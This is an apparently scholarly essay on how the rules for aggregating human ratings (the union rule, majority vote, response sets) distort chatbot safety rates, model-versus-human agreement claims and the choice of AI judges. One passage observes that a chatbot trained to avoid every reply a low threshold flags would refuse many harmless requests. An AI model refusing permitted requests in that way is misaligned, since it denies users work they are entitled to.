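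Half of that panel belonged to the group under attack. If the group had made up only 3% of the panel, a classifier could have called each of those tweets harmless and still agreed with 97% of the annotators. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that weighting annotators equally disadvantages minorities in this way, and they suggest letting the people affected help decide how much each annotator's view should count.

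## Chatbot safety ratings and the rule that one objection is enough

The union rule is the bluntest way to protect a minority of raters, since it flags a reply if even one rater objects. It appeals to safety evaluators because missing a harmful reply can be much worse than holding back a harmless one, but it flags more replies as the panel grows.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is especially useful for studying this because it has far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. People had tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into unsafe replies, and large panels judged its last reply in each conversation. One set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. Another 350 conversations have ratings from all 123 members of a US pool, which the researchers tried to balance by age group and ethnicity.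 They later removed 19 members for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same answer, which left 104.

Each rater of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. One "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so the rule that one objection is enough already applied within each rater's answers. If raters wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions at random, 15% of their verdicts on harmless replies would be "unsafe". Raters of the other 990 conversations answered 24 questions, which would raise that figure to 21%, so the unsafe rates of the two sets are not directly comparable.

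### How many of the 350 conversations were unsafe?

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the 104 raters with Google's trust and safety experts. *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) tried much lower thresholds on the same conversations, using about 120 raters rather than the filtered 104. Their results give the following rates.

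| Rule | Raters per conversation | Share "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 104 | 24% |
| Average of individual verdicts | 104 | 33% |
| Expert label | 1 expert, checked by 5 others | 50% |
| At least one of five random raters | 5 | 76% |
| At least 15% of raters | about 120 | 80% |
| At least 10% of raters | about 120 | 92% |

A union over the whole pool would count at least 92% of the conversations as unsafe, because at least a tenth of the raters objected to that many. None of these rates measures how often the chatbot misbehaved in ordinary use, because the conversations were meant to provoke it. The experts' 50% also results from the sampling, which aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations.

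The experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts were stricter, but they were also applying company policy. For example, they marked a cheerful Fourth of July chat unsafe because it discussed fireworks, which count as regulated goods. Chance-corrected agreement between individual raters and the experts was only 0.20 overall and 0.13 on questions about policy. Lowering the crowd's threshold until it flagged 50% of conversations, as the experts did, would probably still pick out a different set from theirs.

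Majority vote is also unreliable for some of this data. According to AIhub's *NeurIPS2023 invited talk Lora Aroyo on data quality and diversity* (2024), raters split almost evenly on about a fifth of the 350 conversations, so replacing a few raters could have reversed the majority label there.

### Why the union rate grows with the panel

Suppose each rater independently has a probability $p$ of flagging a reply. The chance that none of $n$ raters flags it is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one flag is

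$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, this is 0.14 for three raters, 0.23 for five and 0.95 for sixty. One study could therefore report that 14% of a chatbot's replies are unsafe and another that 95% are, even if the replies were identical and the raters equally sensitive.

Panel size can also change which of two chatbots looks safer. Suppose every rater objects to the same 10% of chatbot X's replies and nobody objects to the rest, while each rater independently has a 5% chance of objecting to any given reply from chatbot Y. With two raters, 10% of X's replies and 9.75% of Y's count as unsafe under the union rule. With three raters, X stays at 10% but Y rises to 14%.

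This kind of reversal happens only when chatbots fail in quite different ways, and it may be uncommon. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark for advice that loses sight of what the user wanted, had two raters score each answer. Both raters flagged the same 7.2% of answers, and at least one flagged 15.5%, but the model rankings under the two rules had a correlation of 0.91. The union rule can be adequate for ranking models within a study if every model faces the same panel. Problems arise when someone compares the rates with those of another study.

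The formula $p = 1-(1-U)^{1/n}$ removes the effect of panel size from a union rate $U$ with $n$ raters, but only if every reply has the same $p$. In practice, some replies offend many people and others almost nobody, so the formula gives the wrong individual rate. In DICES, individual raters said "unsafe" 33% of the time. If that probability applied equally to every conversation, five raters would produce at least one flag on 87% of them, but the actual figure was about 76%. Applying the formula to 76% gives an individual rate of 25%, well below 33%.

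The simplest fix is to report the average share of raters who object, or the rate per rater. Its expected value is the same for three raters as for sixty. But it doesn't show how the objections are distributed. A rate of 33% could mean that every rater rejects a third of the replies, or that a third of the raters reject every reply.

A fixed threshold on the share of objectors is better for decisions about single replies. With 120 raters, a 10% threshold requires twelve flags. A reply that each rater has a 5% chance of flagging will get twelve or more only about 2% of the time, but it will almost always get the one flag that the union rule requires. The threshold needs a large panel to work, though. With five raters, one flag is 20% of the panel, so thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% all give the same results as the union rule.

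Evaluators who keep the individual ratings can also calculate what a smaller panel would have found. If $k$ of $n$ raters flagged a reply, the chance that $m$ of them, picked at random, include at least one objector is

$$1-\binom{n-k}{m}\bigg/\binom{n}{m}.$$

If 6 of 60 raters flagged a reply, a panel of five drawn at random from the 60 has a 42% chance of including at least one of those 6. Averaging this chance over all replies gives a union rate that can be compared with the rate from a five-rater study, if the raters and questions are similar.

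Scoring a model as a safety rater may not require a cut-off. *Annotation alignment* (2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, and found that GPT-4's ratings correlated with this share more strongly than the median human rater's did.

### Groups that a majority can hide

The share of a whole pool that objects is an average of the group shares, weighted by group size:

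$$h = \sum_g w_g h_g.$$

A small group therefore can't produce a majority alone. DICES had 23 Black raters among the 104. If all 23 objected to a reply, along with 29 of the other 81, the 52 objections would still be one short of a majority.

When a panel is small, its verdict also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. In one DICES conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully encouraged it. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but 36% of White raters. (Wang and colleagues give 71% and 44%.) At the first pair of rates, a majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call the reply unsafe 84% of the time, compared with 25% for five randomly chosen White raters.

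Differences between groups are less clear on average than in that conversation. Homan and colleagues modelled about 100,000 ratings of all 1,340 conversations, allowing for differences between individual raters and between conversations. Ethnicity alone did not clearly predict how people rated, but ethnicity combined with gender did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to object, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters responded especially strongly to severity, with an estimated 20% chance of calling a benign conversation unsafe and a 53% chance for an extreme one, but there were only ten of them. Adding these combinations of factors to the model left the share of variation it explained at about 60%, so they matter more for understanding particular groups than for predicting ratings in general.

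*GRASP* (2023) instead tested whether members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. It shuffled raters between groups to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and the real groups still showed systematic differences on the 350 conversations. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, also found that existing ways of combining safety labels erase differences between intersecting groups.

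In the largest follow-up, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts, with about 20 to 30 ratings for each. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders was 1.04 for Gen Z raters as a whole but about 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters, a difference that would not have shown up in a pool balanced only by age.

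Rastogi and colleagues then simulated ordinary panels of five, drawn either from one ethnic group or from everyone else. For South Asian, Latinx and Black raters, there were 24 to 28 images in the "Bias" category that the group's panel would probably mark unsafe and the other panel safe. This is about 6% of the category's 450 images. The researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided earlier raters, so the effect on an ordinary sample would probably be smaller, although 6% could still be a lot of images on a large service.

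Using expert raters did not solve the problem. Raters trained in safety policy marked only 24% of the images unsafe by majority vote. They missed many of the "Bias" images that the diverse raters found harmful, though the number missed depended on the score Rastogi and colleagues used as the threshold for harm.

More recent work looks beyond demographic categories. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected ratings from 100 people on each of 150 prompts, many of them chosen because they divide opinion. Education and past experience of toxicity helped explain who disagreed, and personalising models improved their predictions of people's ratings. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) studied how strongly each group's ratings respond to the severity of a harm. This is useful because two groups can object equally often even if only one distinguishes mild cases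 from serious ones.

The aggregation rule also affects how large the gaps between rater groups appear. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) had physicians and health equity experts look for bias in answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Differences between the rater groups grew when one vote was enough and shrank under majority vote. We should expect this whenever most raters see no problem. If individual raters in one group flag 5% of answers and those in another flag 10%, the gap is 5 percentage points. With panels of five, it grows to 18 points when one vote is enough and shrinks to less than one point under majority vote.

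An evaluator could instead mark a reply unsafe if a majority of any one group objects. This protects small groups without giving every individual a veto, but it can become a union rule over groups. Suppose one person in five objects to a reply, regardless of background, and each group has five raters. The chance that at least one group has a majority against the reply is 51% with twelve groups and 83% with thirty. Group-level rates therefore need enough raters per group and a check against chance like the one in *GRASP*.

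### Should one objection be enough?

The case for the rule is that errors differ in cost. Suppose letting a reply through costs each person who objects to it $k$ times as much as blocking it costs each person who doesn't. Blocking is then worthwhile when the share of objectors is above

$$\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

If $k$ is 9, the threshold is 10%, far below a majority. Parrish and colleagues similarly argue that safety annotation should prioritize recall, the share of unsafe items that raters catch. They add that some failures are more likely to be noticed if the panel includes people from particular minority groups.

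This supports a low threshold, but not the union rule for every panel. If we take the observed share at face value, blocking a reply after one objection makes sense when $k$ is at least 4 for a panel of five raters, but $k$ must be at least 103 for a panel of 104. An evaluator who keeps the union rule while enlarging the panel therefore gives more and more weight to missed harm, perhaps without noticing.

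The union rule is also very sensitive to mistakes. If 104 raters each flag a harmless reply by mistake 1% of the time, at least one of them will flag it 65% of the time. A single rater who marks everything unsafe raises that to 100%, so the result can depend entirely on how well the researchers removed careless raters. Rater consistency may also vary from one panel to the next. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that it differed between two rounds of rating 990 chatbot conversations.

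Over-blocking is the other drawback. Google's experts graded more than 40% of the 350 conversations as benign, but 92% count as unsafe at a 10% threshold, so most of the benign ones must be counted as unsafe. A chatbot trained to avoid every reply that counts as unsafe would probably refuse many harmless requests.

Parrish and colleagues offer a way to catch more objections without enlarging the panel. In simulations, they used a pilot sample to find which demographic group was most sensitive to each type of harm, then filled at least three of the five places on later panels from that group. One flag was enough to mark a conversation unsafe. Recall rose from 79.5% to 83.0%, while precision (the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe by the reference) barely changed, from 96.5% to 96.3%. The method needed 18% as many ratings as asking everybody about everything.

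High precision was easy to achieve with the 10% threshold as the reference, because flagging every conversation would have given 92% precision and perfect recall. Randomly chosen panels of five flagged about a third of the few conversations that counted as safe. With a 15% threshold as the reference, recall rose by a similar amount, from 83.9% to 87.1%, and precision fell slightly, from 88.8% to 88.3%.

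Parrish and colleagues have in mind flagging replies for closer review, where a false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time. A false alarm does more harm if it blocks the reply automatically or counts as a failure in a published safety score.

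## Inference judgements and the claim that a model agrees with people as well as people do

Evaluators often defend the use of an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how they combined the human answers. Some of the best data on this comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree on these judgements. For example, if told that a dog is asleep on the porch, someone who pictures an open porch will say it follows that the dog is outdoors, while someone who pictures an enclosed one will say that we can't tell.

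Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied such splits in 2019, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites their work as evidence that the disagreement is systematic, not just noise. In 2020 Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal released ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each of about 4,600 items. The items come from the older datasets SNLI and MNLI, which use the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, and AlphaNLI, in which people choose between two hypotheses. Some items ended in a tie, for example with 49 votes for neutral, 49 for contradiction and 2 for entailment. At least 80% of annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items that Kohli sampled from ChaosNLI. The votes don't show whether people held different views or whether many of them found two labels acceptable and had to pick one.

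### Why a majority is easier to agree with than a person

A common way to test the claim is to compare two numbers: how often the model matches the human majority, and how often two people match each other. Suppose that on a yes/no task every person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

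of items. The majority of five people is right 94.2% of the time. If a model is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs, it agrees with the majority on

$$0.8 \times 0.942 + 0.2 \times 0.058 = 0.765$$

of items. The model is exactly as good as a person but looks 8.5 percentage points better, because voting has removed most of the human errors from one side of the comparison. A model that is right only 70% of the time would score 68% against the majority. It would appear to match human agreement while making one and a half times as many mistakes as a person.

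The opposite distortion occurs if the evaluator scores each person against a majority that includes that person's own vote. The human figure then rises to 81.4%, and the model, at 76.5%, looks about five points worse than a person. The fair comparison is with a sixth person, who would also agree with the majority of the other five on 76.5% of items.

The size of the distortion depends heavily on the independence assumption, which fails whenever some items are harder than others. Suppose the model and every annotator get the same half of the items right and are each right on only 60% of the other half. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, but two people now agree on 76% of items and the model agrees with the majority on 76.8%. The advantage the model gets from being compared with a majority almost disappears, because voting helps little on the hard items, where the majority of five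 is right only 68% of the time. The assumption also fails if the model and the annotators are misled by the same wording, which raises their agreement without making either more accurate.

Kohli measured how far errors depart from independence, counting any answer that differed from the majority of 100 as an error. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of $k$ judges, they are worth about

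$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Nine language models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on MNLI, so they were worth only 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independence would predict fewer than one. For sets of ten human answers the figure was 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. People's errors are therefore correlated as well, though less strongly than the models', and the 8.5 points are an illustration and not a correction that evaluators can simply subtract.

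Correlated errors can also make the choice of aggregation rule matter less. When Kohli combined the nine models' votes on MNLI by majority, by the Dawid–Skene method and by two kinds of weighting, accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 72.4%. The best single model scored 71.8%.

### Separating clear items from contested ones

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu et al., 2024) showed how much an overall agreement figure can hide. The study grouped MNLI items by how many of five annotators had chosen the most common label. It then compared Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators with alpha between the human majority and the most common answer from repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024.

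| MNLI items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and majority | Raw agreement, model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the model seemed to agree with people slightly better than they agreed with each other. It did clearly worse on unanimous items and much better on the most contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall result is an illusion created by noisy labels, and that the model's real weaknesses appear where people are certain. They found similar patterns in ratings of news summaries and in preferences between chatbot replies. On SNLI, the model scored below people even overall, with an alpha of 0.63 against 0.68.

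The paper also simulated two people and a labeller that answers at random. When the two people disagreed often enough, the random labeller appeared to agree with people better than they agreed with each other. For example, if two people give different answers to a yes/no question, the random labeller must match one of them, while their agreement with each other is zero. Exceeding the level of human agreement on contested items is therefore very weak evidence that a model is any good.

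Unanimous items, at the other end of the scale, also pose a problem. Elangovan and colleagues used the same five votes to sort the items and to calculate human agreement, so the human figure on these items had to be 1.00. Even another person would score lower, as we can see by putting a sixth person in the model's place in the earlier example, where everyone is right 80% of the time.

| Split among five people | Share of items | Pairs among the five who agree | Sixth person agrees with their majority |
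|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 100% | 80% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 60% | 79% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 40% | 68% |
| All | 100% | 68% | 76.5% |

The sixth person looks worse than the others on clear items, but better on contested ones and better overall. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same pattern on MNLI. We can't tell from this pattern alone whether a model is worse than a person.

The MNLI figures do allow a rough check, however. Suppose a sixth annotator from the same pool disagreed with a unanimous five. Any of the six was equally likely to be the dissenter, so for every such item there should be at least five with a 4–1 split, where the dissenter was among the original five. Since 25% of MNLI items had a 4–1 split, a sixth annotator would have disagreed with a unanimous five on at most 5% of all items, or about 9% of the unanimous ones. The annotator would thus have matched at least 91% of the unanimous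 labels, compared with the model's 89%. On SNLI, the same reasoning gives at least 90% for the annotator, compared with 80% for the model. Elangovan and colleagues were therefore right that the model fell short on clear items, but on MNLI the shortfall may have been as little as two points.

Keeping only the unanimous items, known as consensus filtering, would have raised the same model's raw agreement from 82% to 89% on MNLI and from 76% to 80% on SNLI. It would also have removed more than 40% of the items and set the human benchmark at a perfect score, which no new annotator could expect to reach. An evaluator who wants to know how a model does on clear items can avoid inflating the benchmark by using one group of annotators to pick the items and another to supply the benchmark. ChaosNLI has 100 labels per item, which is enough for both groups.

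For contested items, comparing distributions is more informative than checking whether the model matched a narrow majority. In Kohli's experiment, the total variation distance between the nine models' votes and the 100 human labels averaged 0.19 on the third of MNLI items that divided people least and 0.35 on the third that divided them most. Some distance is inevitable with only nine votes, but nine randomly chosen people would be only about 0.18 away on average even if opinion were split evenly three ways. Scoring with alpha made Claude 3 Sonnet look good on the contested items, the same items on which this panel was furthest from the human distribution.

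Elangovan and colleagues propose a distance measure for datasets with only a few labels per item. They group items by the majority or median human answer, pool all the human answers and all the model answers within each group, and compare the two distributions. On ratings of summary coherence, plotting these groups showed that the model Mistral Large 2 never gave the lowest score and hardly ever gave the highest, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median human rating of 5 out of 5. A single correlation would not show this. However, pooling can let errors on individual items cancel out within a group.

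### Clear to whom?

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, sorted items by the models' confidence instead. They chose 1,000 arguments from the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, 800 on which a group of twelve models was confident and 200 on which it was uncertain. Three crowdworkers judged whether each argument was political, and the researchers compared the majority label with the answers of 22 language models.

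The median alpha for agreement between models and the human majority was 0.42 on the confident set. Robinson and colleagues describe alpha as consistently negative on the ambiguous set, which means less agreement than chance would produce. But in their results table, GPT-4o matches the majority on 57% of the ambiguous arguments, which looks slightly better than chance, so their description may not hold for every model.

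The models did badly on the ambiguous set partly because the researchers had picked arguments on which the models had low confidence in their answers. Alpha among the crowdworkers was 0.32 on the confident set and 0.26 on the ambiguous set, so people found the two almost equally hard, and the result should not be read as a finding about arguments that confuse people. Sorting items by human agreement makes people look good on the clear items, and sorting by model confidence does the same for models. An evaluator who reports results on "ambiguous" items needs to say whether people or models found them ambiguous.

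### Comparing models with one coder at a time

A newer study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), took a yes/no classification task from each of 14 political science papers, such as whether a text discusses taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and sampled 100 texts per task. The three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts independently, and 13 language models labelled them following the same instructions. The study compared the models with individual coders, which avoids the advantage that comes from matching a majority.

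On the seven more reliable tasks, the coders' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an average alpha with the coders of 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven less reliable tasks, the coders' average was 0.28, and the same models had averages of 0.29 to 0.44. Some of the models' lead on the less reliable tasks is probably luck. The researchers sorted the tasks by how well the coders agreed on these same texts, so the lower group is likely to include tasks on which the coders happened to agree less than usual.

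Nakamura and colleagues also held out one coder at a time and measured how often the models matched that coder. They called a text clear if the other two coders agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. On the more reliable tasks, average agreement across the 13 models was about 89% on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were 81% and 65%.

The published agreement rates let us work out how a person would have done on the clear texts. If two coders agree on a share $A$ of texts, then all three agree on $(3A-1)/2$ of them, and a held-out coder matches an agreeing pair with frequency

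$$\frac{3A-1}{2A}.$$

This gives an average across the tasks of about 92% for the more reliable group and 81% for the less reliable one. The models were therefore about three points behind a person in the first group and level with one in the second. These averages are a much more meaningful benchmark than the 100% that unanimous annotators score automatically.

On the ambiguous texts, the other two coders split on a yes/no question, so the held-out coder's answer decided the majority. The models' 65% and 66% agreement with the held-out coder is therefore also their agreement with the majority of all three. This is better than a coin toss, but about a third of the models' answers on these texts would count as errors if an evaluator treated the majority label as the truth.

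On a task about whether speakers discussed an adversary's domestic politics, alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Several of the newer models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the disagreement on this task came from an unclear question, which no method of combining the original answers could have fixed.

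Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" at coding texts. But their coders had no training or practice round, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. They also used GPT-5.5 to help draft the instructions and then included it among the models, which may have given it a small advantage. Equal rates of agreement also don't rule out different kinds of error. A model could match people as often as they match each other and still get one type of text wrong every time.

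### When the reference barely changes the score

With enough annotators, the rule for breaking ties between labels has little effect on measured accuracy. Kohli found 28 exact ties among 3,000 ChaosNLI items. The dataset's software had broken them by the order in which it stored the labels, which is unrelated to their meaning. Switching all 28 to the other tied label changed the accuracy of the nine-model panel by at most 0.7 percentage points on any of the three datasets.

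This null result is reassuring but narrow, because ties are rare with 100 annotators and 28 items in 3,000 can't change an average much. Chance affects the majority label far more in smaller panels. If 55% of people would answer yes, most of a random group of five will answer no 41% of the time, compared with about 13% for a group of 100. The choice of annotators can therefore change many more labels in an ordinary dataset than the tie-breaking rule did in ChaosNLI.

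### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turned the like-for-like comparison into a formal procedure that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The evaluator sets aside one annotator and scores both that person and the model against the other annotators. For labels, the score on an item is the share of the others who gave the same answer. Suppose three of the other four said "entailment" and one said "neutral". If the model said "entailment" and the annotator set aside said "neutral", the model scores 0.75 and the annotator 0.25, so the model wins the item. If both gave the same answer, the item counts as a success for both.

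Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as annotator $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The evaluator then tests whether

$$\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the fact that human labels cost more. After repeating this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, the evaluator counts how many annotators the model has "beaten". The model passes if it has beaten at least half of them.

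The cost parameter $\varepsilon$ can determine whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. If the model wins 12 of 100 items, the person wins 18 and they tie on 70, then $\rho^f = 0.82$ and $\rho^h = 0.88$. The result is not statistically significant with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ ($p \approx 0.23$), but it is with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ ($p \approx 0.006$). The same data would therefore let the model pass against an expert but not against a crowdworker. Passing means that the model is good enough given the savings, which is a weaker claim than being as good as a person. The larger allowance for experts makes sense if the concern is cost, but much less sense if experts are used because mistakes are dangerous.

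Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Agreement with the majority can be a misleading measure. On a task with 16 categories of word association, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items but passed, because two crowdworkers agreed with each other only 33% of the time. On expert preferences between chatbot conversations, it matched the majority on 68% of items, slightly above the experts' 66% agreement with each other, yet it failed despite the larger allowance. A model may fail only because there were too few data to tell, so failing doesn't prove that it is worse than the experts.

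The choice of measure mattered less for ranking models. Calderon and colleagues ranked them by the average of $\rho^f_j$ over annotators and by accuracy against the majority, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.92 on tasks with discrete labels. An evaluator who only wants the best of several models will usually pick the same one with either measure. On one dataset of summary ratings, however, the average of $\rho^f_j$ and the models' correlation with human ratings gave roughly opposite rankings.

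Although the test compares a model with individual annotators, Calderon and colleagues prove that a model which always gives the majority's answer gets a perfect average score. A model that faithfully represents a minority will tend to fail. A model can also pass because the annotators were careless or unqualified, so the researchers ask evaluators to report how well the annotators agreed.

The test also requires a record of who gave each answer, and it works best when the same people label everything. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor without that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if the evaluator can be confident that disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, has grown by less than 10%. This allows alpha to fall from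 0.28 among people to about 0.21, but from 0.90 only to 0.89.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with step-by-step prompting and 95 passed with the best prompt for each combination. On ChaosNLI, where alpha among people was 0.28, eight of the eleven models kept it the same or raised it. On the DICES safety conversations, where alpha among people was 0.20, ten of the eleven lowered it. On a set of small photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did, which suggests that the test measures something real.

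The sliding margin weakens the test when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement also went up in 49 of the 71 passing cases, which is welcome if the annotators' differences were mistakes, but if they were real differences of opinion, the model has made the panel look more united than people are. For that situation, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much. They also suggest running the test separately within each group of annotators whose views matter.

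## Choosing an AI judge when raters see more than one right answer

The Alternative Annotator Test and similar checks use ratings in which each person picked one option. Some people may have found two options reasonable and picked one only because they had to. An AI judge (a language model that rates other systems' outputs in place of people) may rate the same two options as reasonable but pick the other one. It would then seem to disagree with those people even though it had assessed the options the same way.

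Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how rating indeterminacy affects the choice of a judge. They use the term for cases where a person or a model may consider more than one rating of an item correct. Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, had described two causes. Some tasks are ambiguous because they don't give enough information to settle what something means, as when raters see "you're killing me" without context. Others are vague because they don't have a clear cutoff, for example for how rude a reply must be to count as toxic.

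### One reply and two ways of asking about it

Suppose a platform asks a large group of raters whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. Of these raters, 30% find only "toxic" reasonable, 40% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable. The platform filters replies that at least half of the raters call toxic.

Under forced choice, each rater must pick one answer. If everyone who finds both answers reasonable picks "not toxic", only 30% say "toxic" and the platform allows the reply. With response sets, each rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. Now 60% mark "toxic" and the platform filters the reply, although nobody has changed their mind.

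If the people who find both answers reasonable had picked "toxic" instead, forced choice would also have given 60%. The forced-choice figure can be anywhere from 30%, the share who find only "toxic" reasonable, to 60%, the share who find "toxic" reasonable whether or not they also accept the other answer. It depends on how people choose when they find both answers reasonable, which the evaluator hasn't measured.

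However, response sets don't settle whether the platform should filter the reply. 70% of raters also mark "not toxic", so both answers pass the 50% cut-off. Filtering the reply because 60% accept "toxic" is a bit like applying the union rule to each rater's own readings, where one reasonable reading of the reply as toxic is enough. A platform more worried about over-blocking could count only the 30% who find "toxic" the sole reasonable answer, and allow the reply. The advantage of response sets is that the platform can make this choice itself, instead of leaving it to how raters break ties.

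Guerdan and colleagues consider four ways to aggregate the ratings. For this reply, they give the following results.

| Aggregation | What it records | "Toxic" | "Not toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | 0 | 1 |
| Soft | The share who pick each answer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hard response set | Every answer that at least half of raters mark | 1 | 1 |
| Soft response set | The share who mark each answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |

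Hard aggregation takes the majority vote, and soft aggregation produces a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose each answer. Response-set shares can add up to more than 1, because one rater can mark several answers. Elangovan and colleagues had already argued for comparing distributions on items where raters disagree, but those distributions also came from raters who had to pick one answer, so they can't show who saw a second reasonable answer.

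### From response sets to forced choices

A matrix describes how raters turn their response sets into single answers. For our reply, it works as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.4\\0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector on the far right, $\theta$, holds the shares of raters whose response set is "toxic" only, "not toxic" only, and both. The vector on the left, $O$, holds the shares who pick each label when forced to choose one. Each column of the matrix $F$ gives the probabilities that a rater with that response set picks "toxic" or "not toxic". The first two columns are fixed, because those raters see only one reasonable answer. The third column describes how raters who see both answers as reasonable choose between them. It would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ if they tossed a coin, and $(1, 0)$ if they always picked "toxic".

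An evaluator who has only the forced choices needs to work backwards from $O$ to $\theta$. A theorem in the paper says that this is possible in general only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that every response set has its own answer option. It assumes that raters make no mistakes. We can see why it holds by writing out the two equations for our example:

$$\theta_{\text{toxic}}=0.3,\qquad \theta_{\text{not}}+\theta_{\text{both}}=0.7.$$

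There are three unknowns, so the share who see both could be anything from 0% to 70%, and the share who accept "toxic" could be anything from 30% to 100%. This is true even if the evaluator knows exactly how people break ties. Recruiting more raters would make the figures 0.3 and 0.7 more precise but wouldn't narrow these ranges.

The evaluator can fix this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable. Each of the three options then matches one response set, so a rater's forced choice shows which response set they have. A "tie" option works the same way when raters compare two replies.

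### How the wrong judge can win

Suppose the platform wants to replace its raters with one of two AI judges and runs each judge many times on the reply. Judge P's response sets occur in the same proportions as the human raters', but it picks "toxic" when a set contains both answers. Judge Q's response sets never contain both. They contain only "toxic" in 30% of runs and only "not toxic" in the other 70%.

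| | Pick "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" | Accept "not toxic" | Decision if half accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 60% | 70% | Filter |
| Judge P | 60% | 60% | 70% | Filter |
| Judge Q | 30% | 30% | 70% | Allow |

If the platform makes its decisions from response sets, Judge P agrees with people and Judge Q doesn't. Forced choice hides this, because Q matches the majority answer and P gets it wrong. Soft labels don't reveal it either, because Q also matches the exact distribution of human forced-choice answers.

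Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that two ways of scoring judges are guaranteed to rank them in the same order only if one score is an increasing function of the other. Forced-choice and response-set scores usually don't have this relationship, because the same forced choices can come from many response sets. The theorem shows only that ranking reversals are possible, so we need experiments to find out how common and how large they are.

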